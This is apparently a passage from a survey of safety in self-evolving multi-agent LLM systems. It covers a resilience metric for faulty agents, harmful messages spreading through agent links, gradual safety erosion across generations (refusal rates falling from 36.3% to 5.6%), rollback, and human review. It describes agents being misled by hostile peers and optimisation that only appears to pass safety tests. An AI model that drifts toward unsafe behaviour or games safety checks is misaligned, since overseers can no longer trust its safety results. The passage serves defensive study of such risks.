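Training both agents gave better results than training only the feedback agent. Some of the difference may come simply from training the answering agent, rather than from the two agents adapting to each other. A closer comparison would train the answering agent alone, freeze it, and then train a feedback agent to work with it. As with AdvEvo-MARL, the test measures resistance to attacks, not whether safety lasts through many more rounds of learning.

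### Structures that tolerate faulty agents

A team can also limit the damage from a faulty agent through its structure. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, measure how well a team performs when each agent has a probability p of giving a random answer in each round of discussion. If F(p) is the team's score at that failure rate, its resilience is

R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp.

A team's resilience, R, is its average score across all failure rates divided by F(0), its score without failures. For example, if a team scores 80% without failures, and 76%, 68%, 52%, 30% and 10% as the failure rate rises from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2, joining these points with straight lines gives an average of 54.2%, so R = 54.2/80 = 0.68. A useless team can have high resilience, since one that always scores 25% has a resilience of 1. Anyone comparing teams therefore also needs to know F(0).

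Measuring the resilience of one ten-agent team on mathematics can take hours. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict whether a team would solve a problem at a given failure rate, and its predictions were right 86% of the time. They then used GRPO to train a language model to design team structures with high predicted resilience.

After choosing a structure, the method collects cases where one agent's answer corrected another's mistake and cases where it misled the other agent. A stronger model uses these examples to rewrite the prompts so that agents learn when to trust their neighbours. The resulting teams were more resilient than those from earlier methods on tests of knowledge, mathematics and chess.

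In ResMAS, Zhou and colleagues found that extra agents and links generally increased resilience. But in the AdvEvo-MARL experiments, unsafe behaviour spread furthest in the untrained teams with the most links. These results are compatible because random answers rarely agree, so more links help sound agents outvote them, while a persuasive harmful message can spread through the same links to every agent. ResMAS covers only random failures, so a structure it rates as resilient may still be vulnerable to a hostile agent.

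### Safety tests, rollback and human approval

Developers could also test a team's safety after every change and return to an earlier version if safety declines. Wang and colleagues propose regularly comparing the agents with the original model, returning to the last verified version, and having people review a sample of the agents' output. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for weaknesses and checking it again before reuse. Neither group has tested its proposals.

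Comparing each generation only with the previous one can hide a gradual loss of safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a system that becomes 1% less safe with each generation. No single step looks alarming, but after 50 generations the system keeps only 60.5% of its original safety (0.99⁵⁰).

Suppose the hotel's team refuses 95% of 500 harmful test requests. Luck could easily change that result by a percentage point, so a fall to 94% in the next generation wouldn't stand out. But if the rate kept falling by about 1% of its value each generation, it would be about 86% after ten generations, which is clearly worse. Developers should therefore compare each version with the first one as well as the one before it. They should also keep some test requests out of the search, or it may select agents that merely do well on the test.

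A rollback needs to cover the whole team. If the developers restore only the programmer, the harmful note about the payment check remains in the shared memory. Restoring one part can also make the team work badly, as the SkillMAS experiment showed, because the other parts have adapted to the newer version. A usable checkpoint would therefore need every agent's weights and harness, the shared memory and G.

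Requiring human approval of structural changes, as some organisations already do, would add a check before the changes take effect. But a reviewer who saw only the workflow AFlow found, which makes three attempts at a programming task and then combines them, would probably approve it. To notice the problem, the reviewer would also need to see that the refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%.
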